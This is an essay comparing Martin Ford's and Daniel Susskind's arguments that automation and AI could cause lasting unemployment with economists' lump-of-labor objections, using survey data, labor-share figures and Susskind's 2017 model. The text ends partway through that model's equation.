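# Martin Ford and Daniel Susskind on technological unemployment and the role of the state

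## Why most economists have rejected the fear of lasting technological unemployment

Technological unemployment is the loss of work when labor-saving methods spread faster than people find new uses for labor. Most economists have considered it temporary. Martin Ford, an American software entrepreneur, and Daniel Susskind, a British economist, think it could become lasting. In their view, machines may leave too little well-paid work, and the state would then have to distribute income by means other than wages. Ford made this case in *Rise of the Robots* (2015, with a new edition in June 2026) and *Rule of the Robots* (2021), and Susskind in *A World Without Work* (2020) and in later papers and lectures. Many economists reply that people have had this fear since the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, and that it has been wrong each time.

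The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during the Great Depression, he called it a "new disease", but also "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He still expected the amount of work to shrink. He predicted that within a century the standard of life in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might by then have satisfied all the needs they feel regardless of what their neighbors own. They would share the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. Keynes's essay has almost nothing on how people who worked so little would get an income, which is the problem Ford and Susskind take up.

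Economists have usually distinguished between a machine eliminating a worker's job and the economy having too few jobs. In 1964, after several years of alarm about automation, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a national commission to study it. The labor economist David Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, quotes the commission's conclusion that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission thought that the number of people unemployed, and how long they stayed unemployed, depended mainly on the general level of demand for goods and services. It still took the disruption seriously enough to recommend a guaranteed minimum income for each family, with the government as employer of last resort for the long-term jobless.

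### The lump-of-labor fallacy

The usual objection to predictions like Ford's is that they commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work in an economy is fixed, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. According to *LOMPIGHEID*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, the phrase probably comes from David F. Schloss, a British investigator of wages, who used it in an 1891 article, "Why Working-Men Dislike Piece-Work".

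In *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, Schloss describes a dockyard worker who made washers and had roughly doubled his output since going on to piece-work. The man felt guilty because he was "taking away the work of another man". Schloss found the same idea in union rules, such as one from a laborers' lodge in Bradford that warned members against doing double the required work and so leaving others idle. He thought this untenable, because the amount of work to be done depends partly on how efficiently people do it. Although machinery was not his main subject, he compared the error to the popular objection to machines. Nobody believes, he argued, that farmers should give up steam ploughs for wooden ones, and finally scratch the ground with their fingers, to employ the jobless. He favored an eight-hour day and expressly left the length of the working day out of his argument, but later writers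 applied the phrase "lump of labour" to shorter hours and to immigration.

The British economist Richard Layard stated the charge more exactly when he wrote that "the one fatal heresy in economic analysis is to take output as given", a passage that Angry Bear's *If There Is Any Such Thing* (2017) quotes critically. If each worker produces more, fewer workers can make the same quantity of goods. Employment therefore falls only if output stays the same, and anyone who predicts unemployment has to explain why it would.

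Suppose 100 workers earn $100 each. Eighty bake bread and 20 cut hair, and they spend everything they earn, $8,000 on bread and $2,000 on haircuts. A new machine then lets 40 bakers make the same amount of bread. If the machine costs almost nothing and bakeries compete on price, the bread now sells for $4,000. Forty bakers lose their jobs, but customers have $4,000 left over. If they spend it on haircuts, it pays for 40 more barbers at the old wage. The economy then has 40 bakers, 60 barbers, as much bread as before and three times as many haircuts. People who believe in a lump of labor count the 40 lost baking jobs but overlook the 40 new jobs cutting hair.

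The example works only if spending holds up. The $4,000 that customers save is income the dismissed bakers have lost, so until the barbershops hire, total spending stays at $10,000 only if the bakers' savings, unemployment benefits or easier credit make up the difference. Economists who make the argument often state this condition. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, holds that expansion in other sectors can more than make up for lost jobs "as long as we maintain aggregate demand". Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* accepts the textbook lesson but warns that governments and central banks may react too slowly. The bakers must also be able to learn to cut hair, and the extra haircuts must be given by people. If a machine can give them for less than a barber charges, the money goes to the machine's owner and the bakers stay unemployed.

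### The historical record and Autor's argument

Something like the bread example has happened on a very large scale in the United States. Autor notes that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, largely because of machinery. Yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century, even as women moved from the home into the labor market, and the unemployment rate fluctuated with no apparent long-run increase. Growing incomes created demand for manufactured goods, and factories and offices took in people whom farms no longer needed. Factories then began to need fewer people as well. *Time* magazine already raised this concern in 1961, but conceded that service industries and offices had made up for many of the losses. By 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), care and service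 occupations accounted for 46 percent of the US labor force and skilled trades and industrial work for 13 percent.

People also kept wanting more, although Keynes had doubted they would. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few people chose to. Workers took some of their gains as shorter hours, longer holidays and earlier retirement, and spent much of the rest, partly on restaurant meals, haircuts and other services that machines had barely changed.

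Autor explains why automation has not wiped out employment by looking at the tasks that make up work. Most work combines several tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. If the remaining tasks are still essential, they become more valuable as the others get cheaper or more reliable. He illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, production is a chain of steps, and a failure at any step ruins the product.

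An employer gains more from a careful worker when machines make the other steps of production more reliable. In a ten-step process where a person does the last step and each of the other nine succeeds 90 percent of the time, all nine succeed in about 39 percent of cases. Raising the person's reliability from 90 to 100 percent then adds about 4 percentage points to the share of good products. If machines raise the reliability of each of the other nine steps to 99 percent, all nine succeed about 91 percent of the time, and the same improvement by the person adds about 9 points, more than twice as much.

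Autor's best-known example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run. Banks employed over a third fewer tellers per branch in 2004 than in 1988, but the number of urban branches grew by over 40 percent, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. The example is suggestive but not conclusive, because bank deregulation also encouraged new branches and tellers declined as a share of all workers. Autor also warns against treating the case as typical.

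In his lecture notes, *The Economics of Work and Technology*, Susskind (2025) agrees that there has always been enough work for people to do, or that technology was not the cause when there wasn't. He distinguishes a substituting force, which displaces people from some tasks, from a complementing force, which raises demand for their work at others. He thinks earlier generations underrated the complementing force because it is harder to see.

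### What the charge leaves open

All of this counts against the inference that, because machines are destroying jobs, there will be too few. We learn much less from it about what the new jobs pay or who gets them. A baker of 55 who cannot retrain, for example, gains little when a barbershop opens. Robert Hoxie, an American economist of the labor movement, saw part of this problem in 1917. In the passage quoted in Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017), he grants that the economists' answer is valid for society as a whole and in the long run, but objects that workers do not live in society as a whole.

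Automation can also lower wages. Autor points out that a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see his pay fall as automation advances. Even people whose tasks become more valuable may not earn more if many others can do the same work. When rising house prices made selling houses more lucrative in the United States, so many people became real estate brokers that the average broker's wage gain disappeared. In the bread example, 40 former bakers looking for work in barbershops could likewise push the barbers' pay below $100. Something similar may have happened to Americans without a college education, a growing share of whom worked in low-paid personal services as clerical and skilled manual jobs declined after the late 1970s. Autor lists trade, weaker unions and tax policy among the other causes.

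Who owns the machines also matters. Autor discusses models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which a burst of robotic productivity enriches one generation of owners, while later generations face weaker demand for their labor. In these models a suitable tax on capital makes the technology benefit nearly everyone, so the real danger is bad government. In 2015 Autor was optimistic about employment because he thought machines were still very far from matching people's flexibility, judgment and common sense. But he also wrote that "no fundamental economic law" assures every adult of a living. Ford and Susskind focus on this lack of a guarantee. Ford expects machines to take much of the new work too, and Susskind denies that people must remain the better choice for it.

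### Economists' views in 2025 and 2026

People who fear lasting technological unemployment are still commonly accused of the lump-of-labor fallacy. The Economist wrote in May 2026 that economists are "allergic" to the fallacy because technology that displaces some workers enriches other people, who create new employment by spending their gains. Ryssdal and Hollenhorst, in *The lump of labor fallacy*, cite the economist Edouard Wemy in a similar argument about AI, with sewing machines and word processors as precedents. Some of the loudest statements come from outside the profession. David George, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the fear of AI as the old fallacy "with updated branding" in the firm's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, arguing that human wants have no fixed limit. Unlimited wants are a good reason to expect more spending, but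 they do not show that the money will be spent on human labor.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported a more specific argument from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently led Britain to burn more of it. Slok expects professional labor to follow the same pattern, with AI making the work cheaper and clients buying so much more of it that employment rises. His argument depends on how strongly demand responds. If AI halves the human work in drafting a contract, lawyers keep their total hours only if clients order twice as many contracts. Demand for food did not grow nearly fast enough to save farm jobs, and those workers had to find other employment.

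Other economists have become less confident. According to Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation*, rising inequality had already led them to revise their theories, and in newer models technology can displace workers and lower wages. Ben Casselman of the *New York Times* describes their earlier attitude as "scepticism bordering on dismissiveness" in an article that The Star reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). He adds that most still see little evidence of disruption in the job market, but now take seriously the possibility that it will come soon (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

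Autor's own work has moved in this direction. In February 2026 he joined the economists Anton Korinek and Natasha Sarin in a *New York Times* round table titled "What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?" (MIT, *NYT Opinion*, 2026). Korinek has modeled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless the state redistributes income. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) still expect AI to change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs. But they call the future highly uncertain and want people to prepare for scenarios that include "complete human labor obsolescence".

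The best evidence of what economists in general think is a survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their own expectations and then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

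The main labor market measure was the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It suits the question better than the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have given up looking. The participation rate was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

| Median economist's forecast for 2050 | Own expectations | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation | 58.3% | 55.0% |
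| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Care and service share of labor force | 52.5% | 57.1% |

In the slow scenario, the median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 59.2 percent. The forecast for the rapid scenario was about 4 points lower, a difference of roughly 10 million people that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI. Most of the remaining decline reflects an aging population and other trends. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected unemployment of only about 6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey's organizers. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. So the typical respondent foresees something like the bread example, with more people in services and most adults still at work, but with the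 gains going disproportionately to the wealthiest.

The economists were much less certain than the medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues pooled their forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found about a 14 percent chance that participation would fall below 45 percent by 2050, which would be unprecedented in modern American history. They also found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would progress. The sample has weaknesses, since respondents were younger and less cited than the economists invited, and only two of the 69 came from the group invited as especially well known. Weighting the answers by experience and region corrects for only part of this.

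On policy, 72 percent of the economists supported retraining for workers displaced by AI, but only 14 percent supported a job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public. The economists split almost evenly on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement, with 37 percent in favor and 38 percent opposed.

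## Martin Ford's case for a jobless future, and the record since 2015

Ford (2015) accepts most of the history that economists cite against him. In *Rise of the Robots*, he grants that Americans who lost work on farms and in factories found new jobs, often better than the old ones. He thinks this happened because machines were tools, and better tools made workers more productive, so employers could pay them more. A machine that runs without an operator competes with workers instead, and as it gets cheaper, employers have less reason to hire a person at the old wage.

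### From tools to workers

Ford first made this case in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, which he self-published in 2009. In a blog post, *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, Ford (2025) compares economists to the Europeans who settled Australia during an unusually wet period. The settlers mistook the rain for the normal climate and built farms on what turned out to be near-desert. He suggests that economists may have built their theories in a similar "sweet spot", when there was enough technology to make workers more productive but not enough to replace them.

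Ford thinks predictable jobs are most at risk. He asks whether another person could learn your job by studying a detailed record of everything you have done in it. If so, as with much office work, software may be able to learn it from the same record. The software would not need general intelligence, because most jobs are narrow.

Earlier machines usually disrupted one sector at a time, so workers could move to another. Ford expects information technology to affect all sectors, including the services that now employ most Americans. According to Garbarino's 2022 review, *The artificial intelligence storm is upon us*, Ford compares AI in *Rule of the Robots* to electricity, a general-purpose technology that spread through the whole economy. He also expects new industries to use labor-saving technology from the start. Google and Facebook, his usual examples, became very valuable with few employees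 for their size.

Ford answers the charge that he commits the lump-of-labor fallacy by arguing that machines may also produce whatever people buy with the money they save on cheaper goods. Output would then grow, but employment might not. He thinks history cannot settle the matter. *Bursting the Optimistic Technology Bubble* (Selinger, 2015) quotes him as writing that the answer depends on "the nature of the technology that arrives in the future".

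The reply is logically sound, but it depends on machines beating people at nearly all the work that spending could move to. Google's small staff is weak evidence for that. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, the economist Robin Hanson (2015) objects that even if new industries hire few people, Ford does not explain why old ones, such as barbershops, restaurants and building firms, can't hire more. Ford has to say that machines will take over those industries too, which is a forecast about technology.

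If Ford is right about how far the technology will spread, more education won't help most of the people it displaces, because software will also learn much of the work they could retrain for. His example in 2015 was radiology, which takes at least 13 years of training after high school. He found it easy to imagine that machines would soon do almost all of the work. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American radiology residency programs offered a record number of places that year. Interpreting images is only part of a radiologist's job, and Ford gave too little weight to the rest. In 2021 he was more specific about what is hard to automate: creative work, work that depends on complex relationships, and work that combines dexterity with problem-solving. He listed nurses, plumbers and electricians among the workers whose jobs were likely to be safe.

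### The seven trends of 2015

In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal had already warned President Johnson, in the report *The Triple Revolution*, that automation would cause mass unemployment. The unemployment rate instead fell from just over 5 percent that year to 3.5 percent by 1969. Ford thinks the group may have spoken too soon, since computers were still primitive. By 2015 he saw seven trends in the US economy that together suggested the change had begun.

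| Trend | Figures Ford used | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnant wages | Typical weekly pay fell from $767 in 1973 to $664 in 2013, after inflation | Pay |
| Falling labor share, rising profits | Workers' part of national income fell from about 65% to about 58% | Distribution |
| Falling labor force participation | 84.5% of people aged 25 to 54 in 2000, just over 81% in 2013 | Jobs |
| Weak job creation and slow recoveries | Almost no net new jobs in the 2000s; 45% of the unemployed out of work for over six months in 2010 | Jobs |
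| Rising inequality | The top 1% received 95% of income gains from 2009 to 2012 | Distribution |
| Worse prospects for graduates | Incomes of young workers with only a bachelor's degree fell nearly 15% from 2000 to 2010 | Pay |
| Polarization and part-time work | About 5 million fewer full-time jobs and 3 million more part-time ones from late 2007 to August 2013 | Quality of jobs |

Only two of Ford's seven trends are mainly about whether there are enough jobs. The wage figures make the break look sharper than it was. Weekly pay fell partly because the average working week got shorter. Ford's comparison of pay with productivity, the value of what workers produce per hour, uses one measure of inflation for pay and another for output. He acknowledges in a footnote that the gap narrows significantly if both use the same measure, though he thinks that method understates the inflation workers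 face.

In *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute blame low wage growth on policy and workers' weak bargaining power rather than automation. They argue that unions had shrunk, the minimum wage had lost value, trade had exposed workers to low-wage competition, and policymakers had tolerated too much unemployment. If machines had been replacing people ever faster, they argue, investment in equipment and software should have accelerated, along with output per hour, but both slowed after the early 2000s. *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) likewise treats the broken link between productivity and wages as something policy can repair, above all through full employment, which forces employers to compete for workers.

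Their explanation fits the timing better, because pay began to lag behind productivity in the 1970s, long before software could do much office work. But American policy can't be the full explanation. Ford cites the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found a significant decline in the labor share in 38 of 56 countries, including Germany, France and Japan, and linked it to information technology making capital goods cheaper.

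### Workers as customers

Ford also argues that mass automation would hurt the firms that carry it out, because most people get their spending money from wages. A single firm that replaces its staff cuts its costs and loses few customers, but if whole industries do the same, they lose the customers they share. This claim is separate from the one about jobs, since demand could weaken even if everyone kept working at much lower pay.

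In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about aliens who come to Earth because they love to work. They are intelligent, learn quickly and want no pay, leisure or possessions. The first businesses to use them make large profits, and competitors have to follow. Unemployment rises and the jobless spend less. Since the aliens buy nothing, sales fall across the economy even though it can produce more than ever. Ford says that robots are workers of this kind. He adds that the rich cannot make up for the missing customers, because a very wealthy person may buy a nicer car but not thousands of cars.

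Hanson had already debated this with Ford in 2009. Unlike most economists, Hanson took the technical premise seriously. In a 1998 paper he had modeled machines that can fully replace human labor, and found that the economy might grow ten times as fast while wages fell below what people need to live. But on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called Ford's theory of mass markets "nothing like standard economic theory". He wrote that extreme inequality may be unjust and politically dangerous, but producers can make what the rich want instead. And if a smaller share of income goes to labor, a larger share must go to the owners of capital.

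In *Response to Robin Hanson*, Ford answered that investment could not fill the gap, because businesses invest to serve future customers. Rising share prices could not fill it either, since they too depend on future sales. He described a rapid transition in which unemployment passes 15 and then 20 percent, frightened households hoard their money, and homeowners stop paying their mortgages. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall. Ford pointed to the recession then under way, in which production had fallen.

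The disagreement is easier to see in a small economy without government or foreign trade. Suppose total income is $100, of which workers get $60 and owners get $40. Workers spend all their income. Owners spend half of theirs and save the other $20, which firms borrow and spend on investment. Total spending is $60 + $20 + $20 = $100, just enough to buy everything the economy produces.

Now automation shifts $20 from wages to profits. Workers spend $40 and owners $30, so total spending stays at $100 only if investment rises from $20 to $30. If investment stays at $20, firms cannot sell all they make, and they cut production until total income falls to about $67. Owners get 60 percent of that, or $40, the same as before.

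Hanson is right that this slump is not inevitable. Owners can spend more on luxuries, or firms can invest more, and investment can run well ahead of consumer sales for a time. Ford's *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, a 2026 book excerpt, estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on the AI race in 2025, although revenue from AI did not come close to justifying it. Ford is right that higher investment is not guaranteed, and that a fast fall in wages could cause a deep recession. However, governments and central banks have ways of supporting demand, so his argument supports using them but does not show that an automated economy must decline.

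Ford argues that spending has stayed strong since 1970 despite rising inequality because households took on debt, which cannot keep growing. Hanson replies that debt rose much less than inequality, and that the world economy withstood rising inequality for centuries. Ford eventually concedes that the economy might adapt by serving a "super-wealthy elite", which he calls the most frightening scenario of all. By then he is objecting to how income is distributed and no longer predicting a collapse.

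Hanson concludes that the robots are a distraction, because anyone who dislikes inequality can favor redistribution regardless of what causes the inequality. I would not go that far, because policymakers should consider the cause when choosing a remedy. Stronger unions may help if weak bargaining power is holding wages down, but they can do little for people whose work employers no longer need.

### Unemployment and the labor share since 2015

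In 2015 Hanson also thought Ford was wrong about the timing. Ford relied on an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson pointed out that the estimate rested mainly on the two researchers' subjective labels for 70 occupations. He added that computers had been getting cheaper for 70 years without any clear rise in the rate at which they displaced jobs. He guessed from informal conversations with AI researchers that many parts of the field would need two to four centuries to reach human level.

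Ford predicted the technology much more accurately than Hanson did. By 2026 AI systems wrote software and handled legal and customer service work, and Amazon had more than a million robots in its distribution centers. Hanson has so far been more accurate about employment. He had bet $1,200 at 12-to-1 odds that labor's share of US income would not fall below 40 percent by 2025, and it stayed far above that.

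US unemployment averaged 5.3 percent in 2015. It was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Participation among people aged 25 to 54, one of Ford's warning signs, had recovered to about 84 percent by 2024. Job creation had recovered too, with about 22 million more jobs at the end of the 2010s than at the start. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that unemployment took nearly a decade to return to its level before the 2008 recession, but jobs came back while machines were improving. This suggests that weak demand after the financial crisis explains more of the slump than automation does.

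Ford's worries about distribution have held up better. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing goods and services in the country. International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), reported that the year was on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. The share was roughly 52 to 53 percent in 2015. (Ford's 58 percent comes from a broader measure, so the two are not comparable.) The drop of about three percentage points equals close to a trillion dollars a year. Because executives' salaries count as labor income, the drop understates what ordinary workers have lost if top salaries grew faster than others.

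None of this shows that AI is the cause. Weaker bargaining power and the high profits of a few dominant firms would have the same effect. Workers can also receive a smaller share of a growing total while employment and wages both rise.

Direct counts of jobs lost to AI remain small. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above trend. But company statements are a poor measure, because managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count omits jobs that firms never advertise.

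When employers post fewer vacancies, people starting their careers are affected most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. After generative AI came into wide use, employment in this group fell 13 percent relative to less exposed workers of the same age, even allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is the best evidence for Ford's claim that entry-level jobs would be hit early, although the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology may account for some of the decline.

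Studies of the wider labor market have found much smaller effects. A report by the AI company Anthropic, quoted in Machine Learning Times, found "no systematic increase in unemployment for highly exposed workers since late 2022". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the head of economics, still saw no significant effect on the US labor market in July 2026. The CEO, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that AI could destroy half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. The ADP result is compatible with low unemployment, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and those who can't get such jobs may take others or stay in education.

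### The 2026 edition

The new edition of *Rise of the Robots* came out on June 2, 2026. Ford says in *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available* that he extensively updated it to cover generative AI and robotics and their effects on jobs. The central argument is the same. Basic Books, the publisher, repeats in its description, *Rise of the Robots* (2026), that more training and education "aren't going to work".

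The technology Ford relies on has changed the most. In 2015 he wrote about specialized robots and programs such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*; he now concentrates on language models and on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He thinks progress in agents will largely determine when white-collar workers lose their jobs. He does not assume that AI will soon match people at everything, and says it doesn't have to, since an employer only needs a machine that can do the job being automated. He also cites the start-up Mechanize, which openly aims to automate all human labor and estimates its potential market, the total pay of US workers, at around $18 trillion a year.

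Ford also still makes his argument about customers. In *Początek końca kapitalizmu* (2026), a Polish interview published by pb.pl in June, he says that a significant part of society will eventually be unable to find traditional work, and that this could be the beginning of the end of capitalism. He is more cautious about timing. In *Rise of the Robots* (2026), an August piece about his views, he argues that AI won't take most jobs until models can learn on the job, as a new employee does. On that view, low unemployment in 2026 does not refute his prediction, but the job losses of the 2000s are harder to read as the start of the process he predicts.

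## Daniel Susskind's case that demand for human work could decline

Ford's argument depends on a forecast that machines will take over haircuts and restaurant meals as well as office work. Susskind tries to argue from a weaker assumption, that machines will keep taking on more tasks. He agrees that technology has so far created more demand for human work, through the complementing force, than it has removed through the substituting force. But he thinks the substituting force could become the stronger of the two, because the same progress that strengthens it also weakens the complementing force.

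### Routine and non-routine tasks

Many economists used to think there was a firm limit to what machines could do. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. A task is routine in their sense if people can explain the rules they follow, as a bookkeeper can when adding up a column of figures. A programmer can then turn the rules into software. Nobody can fully explain how to recognize a face, so tasks like that seemed safe from automation. The distinction also fitted the evidence that in many countries middle-skilled workers, whose jobs contained the most routine tasks, were losing ground to people in both better-paid and worse-paid jobs.

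In *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017), Susskind lists tasks that economists had called hard to automate shortly before they were automated, at least in part. Autor, Levy and Murnane named driving a car, and an early driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn named taking orders in restaurants, and later that year two American chains announced that they were installing 100,000 tablets for ordering. In 2015 Autor named identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app for it came out the same year. The examples are uneven, since the first driverless cars could do little and a tablet can't bring food to the table. The economists had also said they were writing about present technology, but they had expected the limit to last longer than it did.

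Susskind thinks it was a mistake to assume that a machine has to follow the same rules as a person. *Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2021) describes a Stanford University system that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs about as accurately as 21 dermatologists. No doctor had to explain how to do it, because the system found patterns in 129,450 past cases. Some of its developers later worried that it had partly learned to detect rulers, which doctors tend to place next to suspicious spots. That would be a flaw, but it also illustrates how differently from a person a machine can reach a correct answer.

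Susskind's argument persuaded the British economist and journalist Tim Harford (2020), who reviewed his book in *Book of the Week 1*. Harford doubts that translation as Google does it is a routine task, and concludes that economists can no longer assume that large numbers of tasks are robot-proof.

Susskind expects any new line between human and machine tasks to go out of date too. He prefers to describe "task encroachment" instead, the gradual spread of machines into tasks that only people could do before. The idea implies that machines will take on more tasks over time, but not when or in what order.

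A reviewer of the book for the British website UnHerd objects that this is not new. A plastic ruler lets anyone draw a straight line, which otherwise takes a gifted draughtsman, and a camera records a landscape in more detail than a painter can. Machines have long done non-routine tasks in their own way, and people still have work. The reviewer argues that Susskind would have to show that AI has made encroachment faster than ever before, and that he doesn't. The reviewer also guesses that AI would not get far beyond pattern recognition and games with clear rules, because creativity requires consciousness. That guess now looks wrong, since AI systems write software. The point about speed is harder to answer. Encroachment is compatible with full employment as long as demand for the remaining human tasks grows fast enough, so Susskind needs a reason to think that it might not.

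### Three ways technology has raised demand for labor

Susskind bases his case on how the complementing force works. He divides this force into a productivity effect, a bigger-pie effect and a changing-pie effect.

The productivity effect is the most direct. Satellite navigation makes a taxi driver better at finding unfamiliar addresses. If fares fall or the service improves, people take more taxis, and firms need more drivers. This helps drivers only while a person is cheaper or better at driving than software. Once software drives the car, better navigation makes the software more productive instead.

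In his April 2026 lecture *A World Without Work*, which shares its title with his book, Susskind tells the story of "centaur chess". After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov took comfort in thinking that a person and a machine together would beat any machine alone. In an online tournament in 2005, such teams did beat the strongest computers. Then in 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in a day, played a hundred games against the best existing program without losing one, and human partners no longer added anything. Chess is a favorable case for Susskind's argument because it is a single task with fixed rules and a clear winner. In a job that combines many tasks, a person can remain useful for much longer, as Autor's argument about essential tasks implies.

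In the bigger-pie effect, technology makes the economy larger, so people have more to spend, and someone has to produce what they buy. The British economy grew 113-fold between 1700 and 2000. Susskind replies that a sector can grow a great deal and still need fewer people. British farms produce about five times as much as in 1860, but they employ around 380,000 people instead of 3.2 million. Output per worker has risen about 42-fold, and demand would have had to rise by as much to preserve every job. British manufacturers produce about 150 percent more than in 1948 with 40 percent of the workers.

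These figures are good evidence against relying on growth to protect jobs in a particular sector. They are much weaker evidence about the whole economy, because the people who left farms and factories found work elsewhere, and Susskind himself says the pattern has so far appeared only in certain parts of the economy. Automation is also not the only cause of the job losses. UnHerd's reviewer attributes those in manufacturing mainly to outsourcing, offshoring and immigration.

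Those people found work elsewhere largely because of the changing-pie effect. As people get richer, they buy different things, including some that nobody had imagined. In the 1780s no one could have predicted that a national health service would employ more people than there were men working on British farms. Susskind accepts that this will go on, but he doubts that the new industries will need as many people. AT&T, the most valuable American company in 1964, had 758,611 employees. Microsoft had about 131,000 when it held that position in 2019. Industries created in the first decade of this century accounted for only half a percent of American jobs. Ford uses similar examples, and Hanson's objection that people can also move into old industries that are expanding applies here too.

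Firms can also invent new tasks within existing industries. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, displaced workers become cheaper, which gives firms a reason to create new, more complex tasks for them. Susskind asks why this didn't help horses. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, according to Willmore (2020), in *Daniel Susskind A World Without Work*. Horses became cheap too, but tractors and trucks could do almost everything better. People can learn new skills, and Susskind grants that they are still capable enough compared with machines that it is reasonable to expect new tasks for them. He thinks this becomes less reasonable as machines can do more tasks.

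Acemoglu and Restrepo also found a case in which the substituting force was stronger. In the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. This is evidence that a technology can reduce overall demand for labor, although industrial robots are only one technology.

### The "lump of labour fallacy fallacy"

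All three effects create demand for tasks, but people benefit only if they are the best choice for those tasks. This is how Susskind answers the charge that he believes the amount of work is fixed. He accepts that it grows, but thinks economists are mistaken to assume that the added work must go to people, an error he calls the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". HRM, an Australian magazine for human resources managers, quotes him as saying that "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor".

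Willmore finds the argument convincing, and its logic is sound, as is that of Ford's similar reply. But refuting a bad argument for optimism isn't enough to justify pessimism. Whether human work shrinks depends on how quickly machines learn new tasks and how quickly demand grows for the tasks they haven't learned.

Susskind argues that demand for human work could decline even if machines never do everything. Some tasks may be impossible or unprofitable to automate, and people may want to keep others for themselves. But he says no economic law guarantees enough demand for those tasks to give everyone well-paid work, and that it would be a serious problem if even 15 or 20 percent of people lacked such work.

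### The 2017 model

Susskind gave the argument a mathematical form in 2017. In his model, making any good takes two tasks. "Traditional" capital does one, as an oven bakes bread. Either a worker or "advanced" capital does the other, as a baker or a robot might knead the dough. The tasks that workers and advanced machines compete for lie on a line from 0, the simplest, to 1, the most complex. Workers perform better relative to machines as tasks become more complex.

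Firms choose whichever is cheaper for each task, so machines do everything below some cut-off i and people do everything above it. The cut-off is where

A(i) = ((1 − i)/i) × (K/L)

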